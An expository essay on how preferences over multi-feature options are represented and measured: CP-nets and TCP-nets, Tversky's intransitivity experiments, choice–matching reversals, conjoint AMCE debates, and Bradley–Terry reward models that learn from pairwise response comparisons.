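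Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used this procedure to lay out medical records on a screen. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, a physician's CP-net covers six items, including a CT image, an X-ray, a graph and some notes. At first the system hides the CT image and the notes, and shows the X-ray divided into segments. When a reader zooms in on part of the CT image, the procedure starts from that choice, switches the X-ray to its plain version and adds a summary of the notes.

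The sweep can handle any restriction that fixes the values of particular features. But a budget usually rules out combinations of values. For example, a buyer may be able to afford a fast processor or a large screen, but not both. A program then has to compare the remaining combinations.

### Comparing two outcomes

Boutilier and colleagues prove that an acyclic CP-net implies that A is better than B if a chain of improving one-feature changes leads from B to A, and does not imply it otherwise. Papers on CP-nets call this relation dominance. It is broader than being at least as good on every feature, because which value of a feature is better can change as other features change.

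A chain can be longer than the number of features in which the two outcomes differ. Boutilier and colleagues also describe a dinner with a main course, soup and wine. The diner prefers meat to fish. She wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and she chooses the wine to suit the soup, white with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Compare a dinner of fish soup, fish and white wine to one of fish soup, meat and red wine. The net implies that the second is better, by this chain:

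1. Start with fish soup, fish and white wine.
2. Change to vegetable soup, which is better before fish.
3. Change to red wine, which is better with vegetable soup.
4. Change the main course to meat.
5. Change back to fish soup, which is better before meat.

Both dinners include fish soup, but the soup has to change twice to get from the worse dinner to the better one. No shorter chain of improvements exists. The only other possible first improvement is to change the main course to meat, which produces the best dinner of all, so no further improvement is possible.

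So the conclusion about these two dinners depends on her preferences about three others that nobody offered her. Doyle and Wellman's fictitious individuals likewise linked the short and fat person to the rest of his population. If she has misjudged any step, the conclusion may be wrong even if every other statement is accurate.

This net orders 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. It doesn't order vegetable soup, meat and white wine relative to vegetable soup, fish and red wine. The first dinner has the better main course, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup, while the second has only the wrong main course. A fault in a parent feature is worse than a fault in one of its children, but the net doesn't determine whether it is also worse than two faults further down.

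Even when the features form a single line, with each depending only on the one before it, the length of the shortest chain can grow with the square of the number of features. In acyclic nets with no limit on the number of parents, it can grow exponentially. A program searching for a chain may have to go back after an improving change leads to a dead end. The worst-case difficulty of the comparison depends on the shape of the graph. The table covers yes/no features, and every row but the last assumes a fixed limit on the number of parents.

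| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Each feature has at most one parent, and there are no cycles | Time grows with the square of the number of features |
| No loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
| Acyclic, with at most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Boutilier and colleagues left open the exact difficulty for acyclic nets in general.

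The result in the last row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) and holds even if the net is known to contain no contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues had pointed out that finding a chain is a kind of planning problem, in which each row of a table is an action that changes one feature. Goldsmith and colleagues did the reverse, turning planning problems already known to be PSPACE-complete into comparisons between outcomes. Because an action in a plan can change several features at once, they replaced each action with a series of single changes, using extra features to track the action in progress.

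Some related questions are much easier to answer. A program can check whether anything is better than a given outcome by trying each one-feature change from it. If none is an improvement, no chain of improvements can start there. In an acyclic net, a program can also sort a list of outcomes quickly without placing a worse outcome above a better one. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that an online shop could list its products this way. But if the customer's net leaves two products unordered, the list still puts one above the other, and the shop can't conclude that she prefers the higher one.

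### When the arrows form a cycle

The diner who gives 3 points for a suitable wine and 1 for meat needs a net with arrows in both directions between the main course and the wine. Goldsmith and colleagues use such a diner to argue that acyclic nets are too limited even for some simple cases. Her net is consistent, meaning that some ranking satisfies all its rows. It places meat with red and fish with white above the two dinners with unsuitable wine. But it doesn't order the two suitable dinners, so it leaves out her slight preference for meat.

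Other cycles make the tables contradictory. Suppose a diner wants red wine with meat and white with fish, but also wants fish if the wine is red and meat if it is white. Her improving changes go round in a circle:

meat, white → meat, red → fish, red → fish, white → meat, white

Each dinner is better than itself, so no ranking fits. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking whether a net with cycles is consistent is also PSPACE-complete. An acyclic net is always consistent, because we can rank outcomes by the first feature in the list, break ties by the second, and so on.

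Two yes/no features give four outcomes, which can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Sixteen of these rankings fit an acyclic net and eight need a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a result by Xia, Conitzer and Lang that the share of rankings that fit an acyclic net becomes exponentially small as features are added. People's preferences are unlikely to be spread evenly over all possible rankings, so this result doesn't mean that they are usually cyclic.

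Boutilier and colleagues report that acyclic nets worked well in their applications and that they had trouble thinking of natural cyclic ones. They also suggest merging the features in a cycle into one feature. For example, "dish and wine" can be one feature with four values, and its table can then include the preference for meat with red over fish with white. For larger cycles, though, somebody has to rank a long list of combinations by hand, which CP-nets were meant to avoid.

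### Adding trade-offs

A user can't directly state in a CP-net that a gain on one feature outweighs a loss on another, though some trade-offs follow from the order of the arrows, as in the dinner example. If correctness, conciseness and politeness are independent, the CP-net leaves nine of the 28 pairs of answers unranked, whatever the judge thinks about them. Wilson notes that such weak conclusions can leave an online shop with a huge number of products that no other product beats.

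Brafman and Domshlak introduced TCP-nets, or "tradeoffs-enhanced" CP-nets, in 2002. Besides the usual arrows, these have arrows for importance. Two features have to be independent of each other, given the rest, before one can be more important than the other. In the definition that Brafman and colleagues give, X is more important than Y if

x₁y₁w ≻ x₂y₂w whenever x₁ is better than x₂,

for all values y₁ and y₂ of Y and all values w of the remaining features. An improvement in X is then worth any loss in Y. The priority can also depend on a third feature. A traveller may care more about the length of the journey than about the airline if she has to give a talk the next day, and more about the airline otherwise.

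Bouyssou and Pirlot objected that asking which feature is "more important" is meaningless in an additive model until we know how much of each is at stake. In a TCP-net the question has a definite but extreme meaning. If the net records journey time in minutes, a traveller who considers it more important than the airline must accept the worst airline to save one minute. Importance works better for features with a few widely separated values.

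Suppose the judge always prefers concise answers and adds that correctness is more important than conciseness and more important than politeness. These two importance statements settle six of the nine open pairs. One of the remaining three is a correct, long-winded, rude answer against an incorrect, concise, polite one. She has told us that correctness outweighs each of the other features on its own, but not that it outweighs both together. Brafman and colleagues limit importance statements to pairs of features because they think people rarely find statements about more features natural.

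Wilson's *Extending CP-nets with stronger conditional preference statements* (2004) removes that limit. Each of his statements gives a condition, a preferred and a worse value of one feature, and a set of other features that may differ freely between the two outcomes. If the set is empty, the statement is an ordinary row of a CP-net. If the set contains conciseness and politeness, "correct is better than incorrect" covers all 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and only two of the 28 pairs remain open. The user can therefore decide what counts as "everything else" for each statement, as Doyle and Wellman's contextual equivalence also allows.

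This freedom can produce contradictions, such as preferring high pay whatever the hours and also short hours whatever the pay. In *Consistency and Constrained Optimisation for Conditional Preferences*, also from 2004, Wilson derives conditions that guarantee consistency and shows how to find a complete ranking that fits the statements.

*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) uses the structure of a TCP-net to look for a value function that fits the user's statements. The user doesn't have to draw the graph or complete every table. But like McGeachie and Doyle's utility functions, the value function also ranks or ties pairs of options that the statements leave open.

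### Learning a net from comparisons

A program can also try to infer the tables from a person's choices. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) deals with learning from matched pairs, which it calls swaps. No two CP-nets agree on every matched pair, so a full set of answers identifies the net. If the tables are complete, the program only has to ask whether A is better than B. If they may have gaps, it also has to ask whether B is better than A, because "no" to the first question could mean the person has no preference.

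With *n* yes/no features there are *n* × 2^(*n*−1) matched pairs, which is 12 for three features and 5,120 for ten. A program that is given each feature's parents needs only one pair for each row. Suppose there are ten features in a known order and each can depend on the two before it. The first has one row, the second has two and the other eight have four each, so 35 answers are enough. No series of yes/no questions can guarantee finding all the preferences with fewer, because the 35 rows can be filled in 2^35 ways and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities. If each feature can depend on the *k* before it, the number of answers needed is (*n* − *k* + 1) × 2^*k* − 1.

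When the parents are unknown, a great deal depends on how many there can be. A person might prefer concise answers in all but one of the 512 combinations of nine other features, and a program could be sure of finding the exception only by checking every combination. If each feature has at most one parent, six answers per feature are enough:

1. Ask about conciseness with all nine other features at their first value.
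2. Ask again with all nine at their second value.
3. If the two answers agree, conciseness has no parent. If they differ, one of the nine is the parent.
4. Switch only half of the candidates to their second value and ask again. The answer reveals which half contains the parent. Repeat until one candidate is left, which takes at most four more questions.

For ten features, this requires at most 60 answers instead of 5,120. But the method assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that no feature has more than one parent. If her preference about conciseness depends on two features together, the first two answers can be the same, and the program will then wrongly treat it as independent of the other features.

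An analyst can learn less about the tables from pairs that differ in several features than from pairs that differ in one. Suppose the diner who gives 3 points for a suitable wine and 1 for meat is offered only the two pairs of dinners that differ in both features. She chooses meat with red over fish with white, and meat with white over fish with red. She prefers fish when the wine is white, but because she chose meat both times, an analyst might conclude that she prefers meat to fish, other things being equal. Six nets are compatible with her two choices, and meat is better with either wine in only four of them. Her answers to the four pairs that differ in one feature would have left only one net.

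That net still wouldn't show which meal the diner would choose. Another diner, who gives 3 points for a suitable wine and 1 for fish instead of meat, answers all four matched pairs the same way as the first. But given a free choice from the menu, the first diner orders meat with red and the second orders fish with white. To predict their orders, an analyst has to ask them about a pair that differs in both features.

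## How people compare options that differ in several features: experiments since 1969

CP-nets and additive scores both assume that preferences are transitive. Psychologists tested this assumption in the 1950s and early 1960s without finding a clear exception. Amos Tversky then designed experiments to produce one. Later studies found that which of two options people prefer can also depend on whether they choose between them, adjust one to match the other, or judge each alone.

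### Choices that go round in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she takes the more intelligent one. Otherwise she takes the more experienced one. Suppose she has three applicants:

| Applicant | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
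|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

She prefers A to B and B to C because the scores in each pair are within 3 points and the first applicant has more experience. But A and C are 6 points apart, so she prefers C, who has the higher score. Her preferences form a cycle even though she followed a reasonable rule in all three choices.

To test whether people choose this way, Tversky used five gambles, each with a single prize. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, so gamble *e* paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some people to go by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and by the probability when comparing gambles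 far apart in the series.

In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed this pattern. They came back for five weekly sessions and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times in all. One of them chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time.

Since people don't always give the same answer to the same question, Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires preferences in this sense to be transitive. Five of the eight students violated it by his statistical test. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

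In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen students passed a similar screening. When they judged new applicants, about 31% of the triples were cyclical, compared with the 20% that Tversky would have expected from people who satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but sometimes answer inconsistently. However, he had told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These are the employer's two reasons for using her rule, so the instructions may have encouraged the students to use it too.

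Both experiments show at most that some people make circular choices when conditions encourage it. Tversky did not claim to have measured how common such choices are. If his explanation is right, these people choose in a stable way but have no stable ranking of the options.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The employer ignores experience in some choices and small differences in intelligence in others. Tversky showed that cycles can arise even when a person takes every difference into account. With an additive value function, she works out a total for each option and compares the totals. She could instead compare the options on each feature and then add up the advantages and disadvantages. In this "additive difference model", she prefers x to y if

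φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Each uᵢ scores the values of one feature, and each φᵢ turns a difference d in score into an advantage. A disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size, so φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d).

If every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a positive constant, the two methods always agree. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this is the only case in which the additive difference model guarantees transitivity. With two features, the model also guarantees transitivity when the functions are curved, provided they differ only in the unit used to measure differences.

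Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and gives each a score from 0 to 2 for location, size and comfort.

| Flat | Location | Size | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A person comparing flats A, B and C gives extra weight to large differences by squaring each difference before adding or subtracting it. Flat A is 2 points better than B on location and 1 point worse on each of the other two features. That gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so she prefers A. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A. An additive value function with equal weights would give every flat a total of 3.

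Comparing options one feature at a time makes dominance obvious, and it lets a house buyer decide that two differences roughly cancel out and then ignore both. Tversky expected how options are presented to affect which method people use. In an election campaign, for example, voters are more likely to form an overall impression of each candidate if the candidates take turns setting out all their views, and more likely to compare them issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time.

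### Circular preferences or changing ones

A person whose preferences change from one choice to the next can also appear to have circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has been teaching. Her ranking of three places is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive every day.

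Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. They assume that a person has some complete, transitive ranking whenever she chooses, but that it may vary. Let P(x, y) be the probability that she chooses x over y. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z, so

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The professor's choices just satisfy this "triangle inequality", since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The inequality also implies that someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time, and y over z 90% of the time, chooses x over z at least 80% of the time.

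The student who chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time violated some of these inequalities. This student chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time and *d* over *e* 85%, and so should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time. But with only 20 choices per pair, Regenwetter and colleagues found that chance could easily account for the violations. Only one of the eight students in Tversky's first experiment violated the inequalities significantly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky's own test used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one.

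Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, raising the prizes to allow for inflation. They added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. One student violated the inequalities significantly in both sets of money gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. In simulations, their test detected 77% of violations. But the simulated violations were drawn from the whole range of possible choice probabilities, so the test may be worse at detecting a mild form of Tversky's pattern.

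Satisfying the inequalities does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who chooses each option half the time in all three pairs may rank the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. But she may instead have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that Regenwetter and colleagues look only at how often people choose each option, so they cannot identify the preferences behind those choices. He prefers to repeat the questions in blocks and examine the combinations of answers within each block.

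The evidence is still disputed. *Risky decision making*, a later test of transitivity, reports that several new studies failed to reproduce the circular pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, used a simplified additive difference model to review six replications of the gambling task. They found many sets of choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. Such violations could come from a stable rule that produces cycles or from rankings that change, but in either case no single ranking explains all of a person's choices.

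### Features that both options share

People find it easier to compare two English scores than to compare an English score with a measure of motivation. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, tested whether this affects how much weight people give to each feature. Participants predicted which of two students would get better grades at college. Both students had a score for one feature, such as English, and each also had a score for a feature on which the other had no score. For example, student A might have a score for quantitative aptitude and student B a score for the need to achieve success.

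Slovic and MacPhillamy ran five experiments in which participants compared pairs of students. Participants gave a feature more weight when both students had a score for it than when only one did. The effect was substantial whether or not the scores for each feature had the same average and spread. Warning participants not to give the common feature extra weight did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy.

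If the extra weight is large enough, it can produce a cycle. In this example, each pair of students has only one feature on which both have a score, and the judge gives that feature double weight.

| Student | English | Quantitative aptitude | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | no score |
| B | 4 | no score | 6 |
| C | no score | 6 | 4 |

A and B both have English scores, and A's is 2 points higher. The judge doubles this difference, giving A a 4-point advantage, which outweighs the 2 points by which B's motivation score exceeds A's quantitative score. So she picks A over B. By the same reasoning, she picks B over C and C over A, although each student's scores add up to 10.

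The effect looks more like distorted judgement than a lack of stable opinions. The participants were predicting grades, and how well English skills predict a student's grades doesn't depend on which scores a judge has for another student. A participant may have had a consistent view of how much English matters but applied it inconsistently because of the comparison.

The format of the information can matter too. The other options on offer can influence a person's choice, which is called a context effect. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two online experiments, with 954 adults in total, in which changing how easily people could compare the values of different features altered these effects.

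### Choosing and matching

In a matching task, a researcher describes two options with one figure missing and asks a participant to fill in the value that would make them equally good. If the participant trades the features off at a fixed rate, that value should predict which option she chooses when all the figures are given.

Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, asked people to choose between options that they had already matched to be equally good. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important feature. If the options had really been equally good to them, they should have had no systematic tendency to choose either.

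Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), found a large discrepancy using a problem about road deaths in Israel. One safety programme would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 deaths. The other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When people had to choose, 67% took the more expensive programme.

Other participants saw the same problem with a cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Suppose someone wrote that the safer programme should cost $40 million. She would then be willing to pay an extra $28 million to prevent 70 deaths. At $55 million, the programme costs an extra $43 million, so her answer implies that she prefers the cheaper programme. Only about 4% of the answers implied a preference for the more expensive one.

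Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the more prominent feature more weight when they choose between options than when they match them, for example by naming the cost that would make two safety programmes equally good. Matching requires people to work out how much more lives matter than money, whereas a person who is choosing can decide simply that lives matter more and take the safer programme.

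People may have a fixed rate of exchange between lives and money, which choosing or matching distorts. Or they may form a rate only when a task requires one, and form different rates for different tasks. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because there is no neutral procedure to compare choosing and matching against. But if people do have a fixed rate, at least one of these standard ways of measuring it is badly wrong.

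### The two dictionaries

Christopher Hsee compared judging options together with judging them separately in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted to buy a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. Some students saw both dictionaries, while others saw only one. These are the average amounts they were willing to pay:

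| Dictionary | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that the number of entries is hard to evaluate on its own. Few students know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When students see both dictionaries, they can easily evaluate the number of entries, and the larger dictionary looks clearly better.

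On this account, the students who saw one dictionary did have a preference about size, presumably for more entries, other things being equal. But they couldn't apply that preference to the dictionary in front of them, so the torn cover had too much influence on the price.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Options as Information* (2014) that such reversals can be entirely reasonable, because the second dictionary is evidence about what other music dictionaries are like and a sensible buyer will use that evidence. Suppose a buyer would pay $24 for a dictionary of typical size, $19 for a smaller one and $31 for a larger one, and takes off $4 for a torn cover. When she sees only one dictionary, she assumes that its size is typical, so she offers $24 for the 10,000-entry dictionary or $20 for the torn one. When she sees both, she assumes that the typical size is between the two, so she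 offers $19 for the 10,000-entry dictionary and $27 ($31 − $4) for the torn one.

These are exactly the averages Hsee found. A rule with four adjustable amounts can fit any four averages, so the match is not evidence that his students reasoned this way. But it means that a buyer can produce the reversal when only her beliefs about dictionaries change and her preferences stay the same.

This defence is weaker for the road safety problem, where everyone saw both programmes and the people who filled in a cost were missing only that figure. The others might have learned something about what safety programmes normally cost from seeing $55 million, but they would have to have learned a great deal for this to raise support from 4% to 67%.

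These experiments give little reason to doubt people's preferences about single features. Under every procedure, participants presumably wanted larger prizes, fewer deaths and more entries, other things being equal. The procedure changed how much of one feature they would give up for another.

### Varying every feature at random

Market researchers have measured such trade-offs since the 1970s with conjoint experiments, in which participants choose between options that differ in several features. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto explained what these experiments can measure without assuming that preferences are additive.

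In one of their examples, participants chose between two imaginary presidential candidates. A computer picked each candidate's age, sex, race, religion, education, profession, income and military service at random. Six of these features had six possible values and the other two had two, giving 186,624 possible candidates. Nobody could compare them all, and two random candidates would hardly ever form a matched pair.

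Hainmueller and colleagues instead estimate each feature's average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a yes/no feature X, let Y be 1 if the participant chooses an option and 0 if she does not. Then

AMCE = average of [Y with X present − Y with X absent].

Both terms in the brackets refer to the same participant, opponent and values of the option's other features. The average covers all participants, opponents and values of the other features, in the proportions the experiment uses.

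Researchers never see a participant make both choices under identical conditions, but randomisation means they don't need to. Among real politicians, veterans may be older or more religious than other candidates. If a computer assigns military service at random, veterans and non-veterans have the same other features and face the same opponents, on average. When the computer assigns each feature independently, researchers can estimate the AMCE of military service by subtracting the share of non-veterans chosen from the share of veterans chosen. A single set of choices is enough to estimate the effects of all eight features. The method assumes that a participant's answer doesn't depend on earlier pairs or on which candidate appears first.

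The AMCE averages over interactions, so it depends on how often each combination of features appears. Suppose a judge always prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. Among correct answers she prefers concise ones, among incorrect answers she prefers long-winded ones, and she uses politeness only to break ties. Being concise then raises an answer's chance of winning by 1/2 on average if both answers are correct, lowers it by 1/2 if both are incorrect, and has no effect otherwise. If half of the answers are correct, these effects cancel and the AMCE of conciseness is 0. If 90% are correct, both answers are correct in 81% of pairs and both are incorrect in 1%, so the AMCE is (0.81 − 0.01)/2 = +0.40, even though her preferences are the same. For this reason, Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai recommended in 2022 that researchers use proportions like those in the real population.

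### When the average disagrees with the majority

The AMCE of X can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference about X, even if no judge's preference about X depends on the other features. Suppose options have three yes/no features, X, V and W, and all combinations are equally likely. Each of three judges compares two options on the feature she considers most important, moves to her next most important feature if the options tie, and tosses a coin if they tie on all three.

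| Judge | Preference about X | Importance of X | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | last | +1/8 |
| 2 | present | last | +1/8 |
| 3 | absent | first | −1/2 |

For judges 1 and 2, X matters only if the opponent has the same values of V and W, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding X then raises the option's chance of winning by 1/2, either from a certain loss to a tie or from a tie to a certain win, so the effect is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. For judge 3, X matters against every opponent. Adding it turns an even chance on average into a certain loss if the opponent lacks X, and a certain win into an even chance on average if the opponent has X. The effect is −1/2.

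The AMCE is the average of the three effects, which is −1/12. Yet two of the three judges prefer X whenever everything else is equal, so the option with X would win a vote between any two options that differ only in X.

Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) combines how many people prefer a feature with how much it matters to them. A minority with strong preferences can therefore outweigh a majority with weak ones, so a positive AMCE doesn't show that most voters prefer candidates with the feature, though researchers often read it that way.

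Abramson and colleagues also derive limits on how many people can prefer a feature, given its AMCE. For three yes/no features, anyone who ranks the eight options without ties and always prefers X present has an effect between 1/8 and 1/2. For anyone who always prefers X absent, it is between −1/2 and −1/8. If a share *p* of people prefers X and the rest prefer its absence, the AMCE must satisfy

p/8 − (1 − p)/2 ≤ AMCE ≤ p/2 − (1 − p)/8.

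An AMCE of −1/12 is therefore compatible with anywhere from 1/15 to 2/3 of people preferring X, and the three judges are at the top of that range. To be sure that a majority prefers X, a researcher would need an AMCE above 3/16. As the number of features grows, this threshold approaches 1/4. With many yes/no features, an AMCE of 2 percentage points could arise even if only about 4% of people preferred the feature.

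Kirk Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023). They accept that the AMCE combines the direction and the strength of preferences, but consider this an advantage. Real candidates almost never differ in only one feature, so a voter's preference about one feature affects her vote only if it is strong enough relative to her preferences about the others. The AMCE is the feature's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, if the experiment's candidates resemble real ones. In the example, adding X to a random option loses it 1/12 of the votes on average, although most of the judges like X.

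Both sides are right about what the average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures. Abramson and colleagues want to know how many people have a ceteris paribus preference for a feature, which the AMCE does not measure. A researcher could estimate this from pairs that happen to differ only in that feature, but with ten yes/no features, only one random pair in 1,024 does. It would be easier to show participants such pairs on purpose.

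A candidate's expected share of the vote also differs from her chance of winning. If judges 1 and 2 agree about V and W as well, they always vote the same way, so together they decide every election. Adding X then raises a random option's chance of winning by 1/8. If instead they rank V and W in the same order of importance but want opposite values of each, their votes cancel out unless the two options have the same V and W, so judge 3 decides three-quarters of the elections. Adding X then lowers the chance of winning by 1/4, even though the AMCE is −1/12 in both cases. Bansak and colleagues also propose ways to use conjoint data to estimate a feature's effect on the chance of winning.

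## What a reward model learns from comparing whole responses, 2017 to 2026

In a conjoint experiment, researchers choose the features and a computer assigns them at random. A reward model usually learns from pairwise judgements without either safeguard, because language models write the responses and nobody lists how they differ.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later applied the method to chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to score responses, then train a language model to write responses that score highly.

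### From choices to scores

The judges may be paid annotators or ordinary users. For HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, annotators compared two possible replies in a conversation. They chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the data and the more harmless reply in the other half. For PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, participants wrote a prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a scale of 1 to 100. On the website Arena, users write a prompt, compare the outputs of two unnamed models, and vote. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 Arena votes on websites that models built. The researchers removed all ties, so a reward model's training data from this set has no examples in which the user found neither website better.

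Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses A and B, it assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%.

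The reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt and a response and outputs r. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

where the sum covers all the recorded choices. A winner that already leads by 2 adds only 0.13 to the loss, but a winner that trails by 2 adds 2.13, so training mostly corrects the choices that the network predicts badly. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the choices don't determine whether a response is good, only how it compares with other responses to that prompt.

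Each response gets one score, so the ranking is always complete and transitive. Under the formula, if A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, then A must beat C 98% of the time, which is more than transitivity requires. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The fit would be the same for a judge who is indifferent, a judge who finds the three incomparable and picks arbitrarily, or a group that is evenly split.

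*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes using extra evidence about how strong each preference is, calls Bradley–Terry the "de-facto standard". Some researchers have dropped the single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) works with models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses several rankings at once, much as the professor in the earlier example ranked meeting places differently on different days. Its judges were language models comparing jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, so the result may not carry over to people.

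### Three sets of weights that fit the same choices

Suppose every training pair has one correct, long response and one wrong, short response, and the correct, long one wins 88% of the time. For simplicity, let a response's score be the sum of a weight for being correct and a weight for being long. Any two weights that add to 2 fit these choices equally well.

| Weight on correct | Weight on long | Correct and long beats wrong and short | Correct and short beats wrong and long |
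|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The judges clearly prefer one complete response to the other, but their choices are compatible with caring only about correctness, only about length, or equally about both. A million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights on correctness and length.

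Training still has to produce some pair of weights. Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, often the sum of their squares. That sum is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty leads to equal weights. The reward model would then give length as much weight as correctness, although no judge had to choose between the two.

Having judges also compare short correct responses with long wrong ones would determine the weights. If they chose the correct response 88% of the time, the weights would have to be (2, 0). This assumes that the two weights add up. If length is worth more in a correct response than in a wrong one, the score needs a third number for the interaction, and judges would have to compare a third kind of pair.

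### Responses as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when recorded choices can reveal how people would choose between responses that nobody has compared. They use the framework that statisticians apply to medical trials. The "treatment" is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and the outcome is the judge's choice. For every possible treatment, each judge has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′), which is 1 if she would choose y and 0 if she would choose y′. We observe only her choices for the few treatments she receives.

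Three assumptions are enough to fill the gap:

- Consistency: the choice we record is the one she would make if given that prompt and those responses.
- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and responses a judge sees is unrelated to how she would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing.

Their first proposition is that, under these assumptions,

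E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all judges who would choose y over y′. The right side is the share who chose y among the judges who saw this pair. Positivity ensures that some judges see the pair, unconfoundedness ensures that those judges would choose y as often as the others would, and consistency ensures that the choices they made match the choices they would make. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, this share also determines the difference in score between y and y′.

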